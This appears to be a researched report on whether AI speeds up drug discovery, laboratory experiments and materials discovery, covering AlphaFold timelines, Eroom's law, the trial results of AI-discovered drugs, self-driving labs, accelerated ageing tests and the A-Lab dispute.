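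Hill and Stein doubt that this fully explains the missing effect, because plenty of promising proteins remain. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on up to 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein suspect that the neglected proteins are still too poorly understood. Companies seldom test molecules against a protein until biologists have shown what it does and linked it to a disease. For these proteins, AlphaFold may have moved the bottleneck from determining their structures to understanding their biology. The increase in basic research suggests that biologists are now doing that work, in which case drug projects could follow.

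### When could an effect appear?

It is too early to tell from drug approvals whether AlphaFold speeds up drug development. In Paul's model, discovery takes 4.5 years and preclinical testing another year, so a project that began in July 2021 with one of the first predicted structures would reach clinical trials in early 2027. Clinical development then takes about eight years by older estimates and ten by IQVIA's latest, so it would end between about 2035 and 2037.

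| Discovery | Enters trials | Approved after 8 years | Approved after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | Early 2027 | Early 2035 | Early 2037 |
| Twice as fast | Late 2024 | Late 2032 | Late 2034 |
| Instantaneous | Mid-2022 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 |

At typical speeds, no project that began with an AlphaFold structure would reach approval before 2030, even if discovery had taken no time. An urgently needed drug could be quicker, as saquinavir was. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), no AI-discovered drug had full US approval by October 2026. Those that began with an AlphaFold structure would be unapproved by then whether AlphaFold had saved four years or none.

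DeepMind's case therefore rests on a prediction by Hassabis and colleagues that AlphaFold 3 will transform drug discovery. Hill and Stein reply that clinical trials remain a "formidable bottleneck", so even vast improvements in earlier stages may not greatly increase drug approvals in the short to medium run. Both could be right, since even halving discovery time would save only about two and a quarter years.

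### Earlier signs

Any effect of AlphaFold should be easier to see in the time from choosing a target to the first human trial. At the usual speed, a project begun in July 2021 would be about to enter trials. If AlphaFold had doubled the speed of discovery, some projects should have entered trials about two years ago.

There are few public examples of AlphaFold speeding up a drug's development. Henderson describes several ways drug researchers use predicted structures, such as judging whether a protein has a pocket that a drug could fit, but names no drug that reached trials sooner as a result. Hassabis and colleagues say that AlphaFold helped reveal the structure of the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, which could help chemists design heart drugs, but they give no timetable for such a drug.

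Isomorphic Labs is the most closely watched case, and its first clinical trial has been delayed. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and DeepMind, said in early 2025 that AI-designed drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of that year. In July 2025 Isomorphic's president said the company was preparing for human trials (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*). In January 2026 Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*). He later said he "misspoke" about 2025 and had meant preclinical work (Quartz, 2026).

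On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology. Hassabis said the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials", so those trials had not yet begun. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that the company did not disclose the preclinical results, which drug it would test first, or when it would test it.

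The company's announcement does not include the projects' start dates, so it is unclear how slow this is. If the leading project started in 2021, it has taken about as long as an ordinary one. If it started in 2024, after AlphaFold 3 came out, and enters trials in early 2027, it will have taken under three years instead of the usual five and a half.

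## Can better candidates make up for slow trials?

Even instantaneous discovery would save only about four and a half years of a drug's development, but early research could also help by sending better drugs into trials. Faster and cheaper early research has not reliably done this. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, a roughly hundredfold fall overall. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes how computer chips keep getting better and cheaper.

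The tools of early drug research improved almost as quickly as computer chips did. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s. Drug companies together still brought out only 20 to 30 new drugs a year, while their spending kept growing.

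The decline stopped around 2010. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports 60% more approvals in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade, although by 2019 the industry's annual spending was about ten times what it was in the 1980s. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell considers the recovery modest compared with the earlier fall. Many of the newer drugs are for rare diseases, so the average new drug has fewer potential patients.

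### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to explain how research could become less productive while its tools improved. The model gives each candidate drug two scores. One is how well the drug would do in patients, which nobody knows in advance. The other is its result in an earlier test, for example on cells or mice. The correlation between the two scores, ρ, measures the test's predictive validity. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks candidates exactly as trials in patients would, and a test with a ρ of 0 ranks them no better than chance.

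The company sends on only the candidates that score above a threshold on the test. A drug succeeds if its score in patients is above a second threshold, which perhaps only 1% of all candidates would reach. Screening more candidates lets the company set a stricter threshold on the test. If it needs one drug and screens 1,000 candidates, it can take the top 0.1%.

Both scores follow bell curves, so a candidate that scores y standard deviations above average on the test has an expected score of ρ × y in patients, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The top 0.1% of candidates score at least 3.1 standard deviations above average on the test. With a correlation of 0.4, a candidate at that threshold has an expected score of 1.24 in patients, and it needs 2.33 to succeed. Screening ten times as many candidates raises the threshold to 3.7 and the expected score by 0.25. Raising the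 correlation to 0.5 increases the expected score by 0.31.

The table applies the model to a search in which 1% of all candidates would succeed. It shows the share of the selected drugs that do:

| Correlation with results in patients | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
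| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

When a screening test's correlation with the outcome it predicts is 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 14% to 21%, while raising the correlation to 0.5 increases it to 23%. If a company screened a hundred times as many candidates but the correlation fell from 0.4 to 0.3, its success rate would hardly change. A small drop in how well tests predict outcomes could therefore have cancelled out a huge increase in the number of candidates screened.

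Several mediocre tests don't fully make up for the lack of a good one. Scannell and Bosley give an example in which 10% of candidates would succeed and each test passes the top 10%. With one test that has a correlation of 0.9, a company screens 14 candidates for each success. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. A second test can even lower the success rate if it mostly repeats the first one's mistakes. This might happen if a mouse test agreed closely with an earlier cell test but poorly with results in patients.

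The model does not include the cost of either improvement. A company can buy ten times as much screening, but it may not know how to raise a test's correlation with results in patients by 0.1, or how to tell whether it has. If researchers tried 100 drugs in both the test and patients and found a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would be about 0.15 either way. Few tests have been checked against nearly that many drugs.

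### Did the tests get worse?

Scannell and Bosley suspect that researchers have used up the diseases for which they had good tests. Animal tests were good at predicting which drugs would treat bacterial infections and high blood pressure, so companies found effective drugs for both. The patents then expired, and cheap generic copies left little profit in looking for more. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, where laboratory tests predict poorly. The average test in use could therefore have become less predictive without any single test getting worse.

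A common rival explanation is that companies found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that this is circular if the only evidence for it is that research has become less productive. But their own theory is similar, with good tests running out instead of easy drugs.

Other explanations have nothing to do with finding drugs. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* lists more cautious regulators, stricter demands for evidence, and companies' habit of adding staff and complexity. Cheap generics also make it harder to show that a new drug is worthwhile, even when early tests predict well. Doctors in the 1950s tried new drugs on patients in ways that would now be unacceptable, which was dangerous but very informative.

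Nobody has measured how the average correlation changed over those decades, so the model shows only that worse tests could have caused the decline. The recovery since 2010 offers some support for this explanation, because much of it came from rare diseases and cancers with simple genetic causes, for which researchers can now build better laboratory models. But many rare diseases have no cheap generic for a new drug to beat, so the recovery fits the other explanations too.

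*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* (Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip containing human liver tissue that did better than animal tests. In a blinded comparison, it caught 87% of the drugs known to damage the liver, with no false alarms. Scannell argues that companies invest too little in developing better tests because they can patent a new molecule, whereas competitors can share most of the benefit of a better test. He also expects AI to help less with tests than with chemistry, because the data on poorly treated diseases are too unreliable to train it well.

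### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

If AI improved only the molecules, its drugs should do well in Phase I, which mainly checks safety, but no better than others in Phase II, which tests whether acting on the target helps patients. The results so far fit that pattern. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 75 AI-discovered drugs that had entered trials. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of these, 24 had finished Phase I, with 21 successes, and ten had finished Phase II, with four successes.

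| | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 54–66% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 31–36% |

The Phase I result is probably not just luck, but the Phase II result is compatible with AI making drugs either much better or much worse. The sample also isn't random. Singhera and colleagues report that 67 of the 75 drugs were still in trials in 2023, and the drugs that finish first may not be typical.

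IQVIA's later comparison, which found a 75% success rate in Phase I, is more careful in some ways because IQVIA checked that each programme used AI. This left a small group, with too few drugs in Phase III to analyse. The lack of a difference in Phase II is encouraging, because if AI had only helped weak drugs pass Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II.

Familiar targets could explain part of the Phase I advantage. Most programmes in IQVIA's group used AI to design molecules for known targets. Singhera and colleagues cite an objection by Bender and others that such drugs are less likely to cause unexpected safety problems because they are based on established biology and chemistry. A fairer test of AI would compare drugs aimed at the same targets.

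Even so, a real improvement in Phase I would be valuable. If 88% of drugs passed instead of the 54% in Paul's model, and later success rates stayed the same, a company would get 1.6 times as many approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials.

A candidate found quickly is not necessarily a good one. DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive–compulsive disorder designed with the AI company Exscientia, became a candidate in less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. Only 350 compounds were made and tested. The drug entered trials in 2020, but its developers dropped it in 2022, before Phase II. Sharma and colleagues say the public record gives no specific scientific reason for dropping it.

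### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is an unusually informative case because AI helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, wanted to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Untreated patients typically live two to three years after diagnosis. One AI system used data from patients' tissue and the scientific literature to rank possible target proteins, and it put TNIK first. Researchers had linked TNIK to scarring but had not studied it as a target for this disease.

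A second AI system designed molecules to block TNIK. The first strong binders dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so chemists had to make and test further rounds of molecules. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that getting from the search for a target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years from the start of a project to a candidate, so AI may have saved 1 to 2.5 years.

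The trials have not gone unusually fast. Rentosertib entered Phase I in 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in Phase III on 9 September 2026. That is about five years, compared with four for Phases I and II in Paul's model. If Phase III and regulatory review take the usual four years, approval would come in late 2030, at least ten years after the project began. Even if choosing the target and designing the molecule had taken no time, approval would come only 18 months earlier.

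Rentosertib will do more for patients if AI picked the right target. The Phase IIa trial ran at 21 sites in China, according to De, Chakraborty and Banerjee (2026) in *Redefining drug discovery*. In the trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and doctors measured how much air the patients could forcefully breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by 98.4 millilitres on average at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

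This is promising but weak evidence. The trial mainly tested safety. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual cases could have shifted the averages. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Phase III should give a much clearer answer. Even if rentosertib works, it will face the problem Scannell describes, because the two main existing drugs for the disease are about to lose their patents. Drug Discovery News reports that this will make them cheaper and hard to displace.

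### When better candidates save time

Better early research can get around Amdahl's limit on time savings by making later success more likely or by making trials smaller.

A higher success rate can shorten the wait for a drug that works, even if each drug's trials take just as long. Suppose a company tests drugs for a disease one after another, and each Phase II trial takes two and a half years. At a 34% success rate, it needs 2.9 trials on average, or about seven years and four months, to get a success. At 44%, it needs 2.3 trials and saves about 20 months. The saving is smaller if several companies test different drugs at the same time.

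Smaller trials would also speed up the drugs that were going to succeed anyway. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's average effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. Early research could make trials smaller by identifying which patients will benefit. If a drug works in only half of patients with a disease, a trial open to all of them would measure half the average effect and need four times as many patients as a trial limited to those the drug can help. Doctors would have to check two patients for each one they enrolled in the smaller trial, so enrolment would take about half as long as in the larger one. If the larger trial would take 16.3 months to enrol, the average in 2025, this would save about eight months.

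Regulators may still want a large trial to look for rare side effects, however well the drug works. A smaller trial also doesn't shorten the time each patient has to be followed. If researchers need to know how patients are doing after a year, the trial will run for at least a year after the last patient joins.

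## Which experiments cannot be hurried?

Like clinical trials, many laboratory experiments have a built-in wait. The time an experiment takes has four parts: preparation, waiting for equipment, the process under study, and analysis. Robots and AI can shorten the preparation, the wait for equipment and the analysis. The time taken by the process itself is called experimental latency. Cells need time to grow, a mixture to react and a battery to wear out, however much labour, equipment or computing is available.

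### Where the time goes

The waiting that an experiment requires can be a small part of a project's total time. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks in which the AI model GPT-5 looked for a cheaper recipe for making protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots in Ginkgo's laboratory made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Each mixture had to incubate for 20 hours, so the six rounds needed at least five days, but the whole project took six months.

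People spent some of the remaining time preparing and loading the ingredients, buying new ones that GPT-5 suggested, and improving the DNA and the cell extract between rounds. Equipment was sometimes in short supply, and incubation times could differ from the planned 20 hours when the laboratory was busy. If everything except incubation had been instantaneous, the project would have been about 36 times as fast.

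*The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) forecasts that research could become up to 100 times faster once projects no longer stall while people analyse data, plan the next experiment or arrange to use shared facilities. By Amdahl's law, a 100-fold speedup is possible only if the steps that cannot be sped up take no more than 1% of a project's current time.

Preparation can be slow for reasons outside the laboratory. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval. Robotic laboratories also take preparation, because they usually run only the procedures that their engineers set them up for. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) describes AI agents that plan the layout, write the controls and develop the robots' skills for a new experiment. In the demonstration, robots made quantum dots, which are tiny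 semiconductor crystals, in 96 small wells. Better agents could shorten the set-up, but not the eight hours that the mixtures spent at 60 °C.

### How long the process takes

Human cells in a dish typically double about once a day, so growing a thousand cells into a million takes about ten days. The bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, so the same growth would take less than three and a half hours. Researchers who can use bacteria instead of human cells therefore save more time than they could by using robots.

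Geneticists who study a mutation in mice often have to breed it into a standard strain over several generations. Grove, Eckardt and McLaughlin (2016), in *High-Speed Mouse Backcrossing Through the Female Germ Line*, put each generation at 10 to 11 weeks, because pregnancy takes three weeks and males need another seven or eight to mature. Genetic tests can identify the offspring closest to the standard strain, which cuts the work to about five generations, but those can still take over a year. Grove and colleagues also shortened most generations to seven weeks by breeding from females, which can ovulate from three weeks of age with treatment. The whole project took less than ten months.

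To find out whether a drug causes cancer, companies may give it to rats for two years. They usually run this study alongside clinical trials, so it seldom delays approval. *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence* explains that since 2022, international guidelines have let companies argue in some cases that existing evidence makes the rat study unnecessary.

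A stability test must run for two years to show directly that a drug lasts two years on the shelf. But regulators normally accept an application with 12 months of data from ordinary storage and six months from warmer storage, and companies extrapolate the rest of the shelf life.

Some delays that seem unavoidable depend on the method used. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated laboratory that fused powders into solid materials in ten minutes instead of two to six hours.

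### More robots or fewer rounds

Laboratory robots save time mainly by running many experiments at once and working through the night. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a chemistry robot that did 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. Each would have taken about half a day by hand, so the robot was roughly 40 times as fast. But it ran them in 43 batches of about four and a half hours each. If a chemist needed each result before starting the next experiment, 43 experiments would take about three weeks by hand and eight days with the robot, which is less than three times as fast.

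Take a project with six rounds of eight weeks, in which each round's results decide what to test next. It lasts 48 weeks with one robot or a thousand. More robots help only if the laboratory tests options before it knows whether it will need them. If each round compares ten options and builds on the best one, merging two rounds means testing all ten follow-ups to all ten options:

| Rounds | Experiments per round | Total experiments | Weeks |
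|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 48 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 24 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 16 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 8 |

Halving the time takes five times as many experiments, which a robotic laboratory may well manage. Doing everything in one round takes a million experiments. If the six choices don't affect one another, though, the laboratory can test all 60 options in a single round and combine the best option for each choice. But if a round needs something that the previous round produced, such as the parents of the next generation of mice, the laboratory can't merge the two rounds, however many robots it has.

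Large batches also reduce the value of using software to choose experiments. Adesiji and colleagues found that software's advantage over random choice usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, after which random choice starts to catch up.

### What self-driving laboratories have achieved

Laboratories that combine robots with software that chooses the experiments have reported large speed-ups, but most of these are measured in number of experiments rather than time. Adesiji and colleagues found a median sixfold reduction in the number of experiments needed, with individual results ranging from 1.3-fold to 100-fold. Only about 40% of the 111 studies in their search tried to measure performance against an alternative. Of the 33 comparisons they list, seven ran new physical experiments with both methods. The others replayed old data or used computer models.

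The GPT-5 project's best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), reaching that cost took three rounds and two months once GPT-5 had a computer, internet access and the paper describing the earlier record. GPT-5's designs may not account for the whole saving, because people had also improved the DNA and cell extract by then. The result covers only one protein.

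Physicists at Sandia National Laboratories used AI to improve fourfold on their best result in controlling LED light in about five hours. The lab's *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control* compares this with the years the team had expected to need, but that baseline is a guess. Optics also suits this approach unusually well, because light responds almost instantly.

Claims of hundredfold speed-ups are harder to interpret because their baselines are vague. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* compares a company that looks for fluids to cool data centres with "conventional methods". Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* compares A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in California, with a human researcher. The same article mentions a much smaller gain for a longer piece of work. Roche said AI had helped it develop a cancer drug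 candidate 25% faster.

### Accelerated ageing

Heat speeds up most chemical reactions, so engineers often keep a product somewhere hot and calculate how long the same damage would take at its normal temperature. They use the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(E/R) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The two temperatures are in kelvins, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction depends on temperature.

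Small errors in the activation energy, E, can greatly change the estimate of how many years of ageing a test represents. *Materials Selection, Environmental Ageing, and Circular Design of Canine Vehicle Restraint Systems*, a review of dog restraints for cars, gives E for a reaction in polyurethane foam as 87 kilojoules per mole in one formulation and 108 in another. Ageing at 80 °C is therefore either 44 or 110 times as fast as at 40 °C, so 1,000 hours of testing at 80 °C could represent 5 years or 12.5 years at 40 °C.

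A common shortcut is to assume that reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise in temperature. *Impact of Shelf-Life Simulation on a Self-Adhesive Composite* used this rule to treat 60 days at 60 °C as about 28 months at room temperature for a dental material. This assumes an activation energy of about 57 kJ/mol. If it were 87 kJ/mol, the same 60 days would represent more than nine years.

Heat can also cause damage that would never happen in normal use. *Food-Grade Emulsion Gels as Nutrient Delivery Systems* gives the example of a gel that melts at the test temperature but not in storage. Testing at only two temperatures can hide this sort of problem. In *Thermostability of tetanus toxoid vaccine encapsulated in metal-organic frameworks*, researchers measured how fast a vaccine lost activity at 40 °C and 60 °C, then extrapolated to cooler storage, repeating the calculation a million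 times to allow for measurement error. But a line through two points always fits, so the calculation can't show whether a different reaction dominates at cooler temperatures.

Accelerated ageing has worked for some batteries. *Theory of SEI Formation in Rechargeable Batteries* (2012) used up to 105 days of data at 30–60 °C to predict reasonably well how much capacity a battery would lose over 400 days at 15 °C. The prediction relied on a physical model of the layer that builds up on one electrode.

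Results from one battery may not carry over to another, even one with the same chemistry. *Analysis of Lithium-ion Battery Cells Degradation Based on Different Manufacturers* (2020) compared cells from Sony and BYD after 30 months of storage. The Sony cell lost 16 times as much capacity at 35 °C as at 10 °C, while the BYD cell lost only 1.7 times as much. Applying the Sony ratio to the BYD cell's loss at 35 °C would have predicted a loss of 0.6% at 10 °C, but the actual loss was 6%.

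The surest way to check an Arrhenius prediction of battery aging is to wait. *A decade of insights* (Lam, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports data on commercial batteries that aged in storage for up to 13 years, and uses them to measure the errors in such predictions. By the time such data exist, manufacturers have moved on to newer designs.

### Human tissue on a chip

An organ-on-chip system keeps living human cells in tiny channels with fluid flowing past them, so they behave more like an organ than cells in a dish do. It can give results in days or weeks and might replace some animal tests.

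The liver chip that caught 87% of harmful drugs without a false alarm did much better than older methods. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (Soheili, Gilzad Kohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that animal tests and conventional cell tests typically catch 50–70%. But the comparison covered only 27 drugs, some of them harmless, so the chip's true false-alarm rate could be well above zero.

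US law stopped requiring animal tests for new drugs in December 2022, and the US drug regulator accepted a liver chip into a pilot programme in September 2024. Drug companies have still been slow to adopt chips, partly because the field lacks strict standards for reproducibility. There is also less evidence for combining computer models with kidney, lung and brain chips than with liver chips. A chip that runs for a few weeks can't show directly whether a drug causes tumours after two years.

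### Predicting the result early

Researchers can also stop an experiment early if a marker they can already measure predicts the outcome. But the marker can improve while the outcome gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate.

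Battery researchers have had more success. A full life test of 1,000 charges and discharges takes a few months to several years, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026). Lab Manager's *Team Predicts the Useful Life of Batteries with Data and AI* reports that in 2019 researchers used data from early cycles to predict battery life to within 9%.

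Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, tried a harder version. They trained their model only on public data from small cylindrical batteries, then predicted the lives of 123 much larger cells from the manufacturer Farasis. For about half the cells, they used the first 50 cycles and a physics simulation to estimate what was happening inside them. The model predicted the other cells' lives from the planned charging conditions and its own earlier predictions. The average error was 7.2%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that full tests of all the cells would take 1,333 days and their method would take 33 days.

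The model's error was about 7% whether or not it had early data on a group of cells, but its typical error was 142 cycles for groups without early data and 56 cycles for the others. Farasis also funded the work. *Battery Lifetime Prediction using Data-driven Modeling Approaches* (2026) warns that many earlier methods have not been shown to work outside the operating conditions they were trained on. Simulation doesn't remove the problem, because it can include only the kinds of damage researchers already understand, and Zhang and colleagues note that experts still debate how batteries degrade.

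A battery maker can limit the risk by using early predictions to choose a design, then running one full test on the winner. Suppose it needs four rounds of design and a full test takes a year. Full tests in every round would take four years. With one-month early tests, the four rounds take four months, and the final full test brings the total to 16 months. If the winner fails that test, the company has to start again. The average total is 20 months if winners pass 80% of the time, but if they pass only a third of the time, it rises to four years, the same as running full tests in every round.

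## Can predicted materials be made, and how long do they take to reach use?

Computers can now propose new materials far faster than laboratories can make them. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that it predicted to be stable. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) counts about 4.4 million simulated structures in GNoME and two other databases. Proposed crystals now outnumber those chemists have made by more than ten to one.

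### How researchers predict stability

Researchers usually estimate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), a method from quantum mechanics, or with faster AI models trained on DFT results. They then compare that energy with the energy of the same atoms as pure elements:

formation energy = (energy of the compound − energy of the separate elements) / number of atoms

The usual unit is the millielectronvolt (meV) per atom. A negative formation energy means the elements would release energy by combining. That alone doesn't make the compound stable, because the atoms might reach an even lower energy by forming something else.

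Suppose two elements, A and B, have one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −400 meV per atom. A chemist wants to know whether A₃B would be stable. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each, averaging −200 meV per atom. If the calculated formation energy of A₃B is −230, it is 30 lower than the mixture's, and A₃B should be stable. If it is −150, A₃B should tend to break up into AB and A, even though its formation energy is negative.

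To do this for every composition at once, researchers plot formation energy against composition and draw a line under the points, as if pulling a string tight beneath them. This line, called the convex hull, gives the lowest energy that any mixture of the known phases (parts of a material with a single structure) can reach. Researchers predict that a new compound is stable if its energy lies on or below the hull.

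### Why the prediction can fail

The hull normally describes perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic materials in furnaces. Heat favours disorder because atoms can be arranged in many more ways when two elements share the same sites at random than when each has its own. If the two elements mix in equal numbers, disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared site, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin. At 1,000 °C, this is 76 meV. If half the atoms in a crystal share sites in this way, the reduction is 38 meV per atom, which is more than the margin by which many predicted compounds are more stable than the alternatives.

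Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that about half the entries in the main database of known inorganic crystals contain some disorder.

The hull can also be wrong because it includes only the phases that someone has calculated. If a more stable competing phase is missing, an unstable compound appears stable. Errors in the energies also matter when margins are small. Of 31 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues found in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For two compounds of titanium and platinum with silicon or germanium, the databases differed by about 100 meV per atom.

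Some predicted structures are so unstable that the slightest vibration would shift the atoms into a different arrangement. Researchers can check for this by calculating how the crystal vibrates.

The convex hull can be used to predict whether a compound is stable, but not how to make it. The ingredients have to form the intended compound before they get stuck as a different one. The temperature has to be high enough for atoms to move around but low enough that none of the ingredients boil away.

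A material's distance from the hull can also wrongly suggest that it can't be made. The Materials Project, a large public database, lists 21 forms of silicon dioxide within 10 meV of the hull, but Prein and colleagues point out that cristobalite, one of the most common real forms, is not among them.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known attempt to make predicted compounds in large numbers was at A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in California. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab had tried to make 58 compounds and had produced 41 new ones. The targets lay on or near the Materials Project's hull, and the team had cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

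Laboratories usually identify a compound by firing X-rays at a powdered sample and comparing the resulting pattern with the expected one. An ordered crystal and a disordered version of it can give very similar patterns, so the analyst must test for both. Leeman and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that none of the 41 compounds was new. About two-thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and other chemists had already reported most of the rest.

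Szymanski and colleagues published a correction in 2026 that lowered the count to 36 of 57. They explained that the targets were new to A-Lab's prediction software but not necessarily to science, and that they counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

A robotic laboratory that can make most of the compounds on a list is useful even if chemists already know them. But the A-Lab results are poor evidence that predictions lead to new materials. Leeman and colleagues argue that a disordered compound is a different material from the ordered one the computer predicted. If researchers chose the compound for its calculated properties, the disordered version may lack them.

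### A stricter test

Di Gianluca and colleagues chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, which takes a few minutes, and kept eight of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week so the atoms could settle into order. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

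| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A structure that at least one database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other phases | 11 |
| Not the predicted structure, and not identified | 4 |

Only eight of the 34 formed an ordered compound with the intended composition, and chemists had already reported three of those. Four of the others had ordered structures that nobody had reported before, although a study from 1974 had listed one of the compositions without its structure. This leaves three compounds that were entirely new, or 9% of the targets. (The eighth was a new composition, but its type of structure was already known for the same three elements.)

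The other 26 compounds may still be possible to make. Melting a sample and cooling it quickly can freeze in disorder that a slower method might avoid, although two of the samples held at 1,000 °C for a week still lacked the predicted order. X-ray measurements were also inconclusive for three of the ten disordered cases, in two of them because iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically.

Three quick checks would have removed most of the failures. Eleven of the targets were below the hull in one of the databases, passed the vibration check, and had a less than 20% chance of disorder according to an AI model that uses only the composition. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. Attempting only these 11 would have saved two-thirds of the laboratory work and still produced all eight successes. However, Di Gianluca and colleagues found this pattern after they had seen the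 results, so the checks would probably work less well on new compounds.

### Why success rates vary so much

Other laboratories have had success rates from 0% to 94%:

| Test | How the researchers chose the compounds | Formed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues (2015) | One well-understood chemical family | 15 of 16 |
| A-Lab, after the correction | On or near the hull of a database | 36 of 57, including partly disordered versions |
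| Prein and colleagues | From databases, ranked by an AI model | 7 of 16, most of them already known |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | From databases, on or near the hull | 6 of 34 |
| Narayan and colleagues (2016) | Sulfides and selenides with no known relatives | 0 of 15 |

The results vary partly because the teams defined success differently. A-Lab's score might be close to zero by the Florida team's standard.

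The choice of compounds matters too. Gautier and colleagues considered only compounds that combine three elements in equal numbers and have 18 outer electrons, a family that chemists understand well. Many of their predictions were also clear-cut. Six of the compounds they made were predicted to be more stable than the alternatives by at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the typical margin among those that formed in Florida. Narayan and colleagues calculated their hulls with similar care, but they looked at combinations of elements with no known three-element compound, and some of those combinations may not form one.

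The Florida results fit this explanation. None of the ten targets from combinations with no known three-element compound formed, and only three of the 16 from combinations with exactly one did. The remaining eight targets had already passed a check for disorder, and five of them formed. But those five include all three that other chemists had reported, while the three entirely new compounds came from the group of 16. A laboratory can therefore raise its success rate by staying close to known chemistry, but it will find fewer new materials.

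Prein and colleagues trained an AI model to predict which compounds a laboratory could make, using examples of compounds that chemists had and had not reported making. When they tested it on compounds held back from training, chemists had already made 76% of its picks, compared with 53% of those picked by a simple rule based on distance from the hull. The true figures may be higher, because some unreported compounds may also be makeable.

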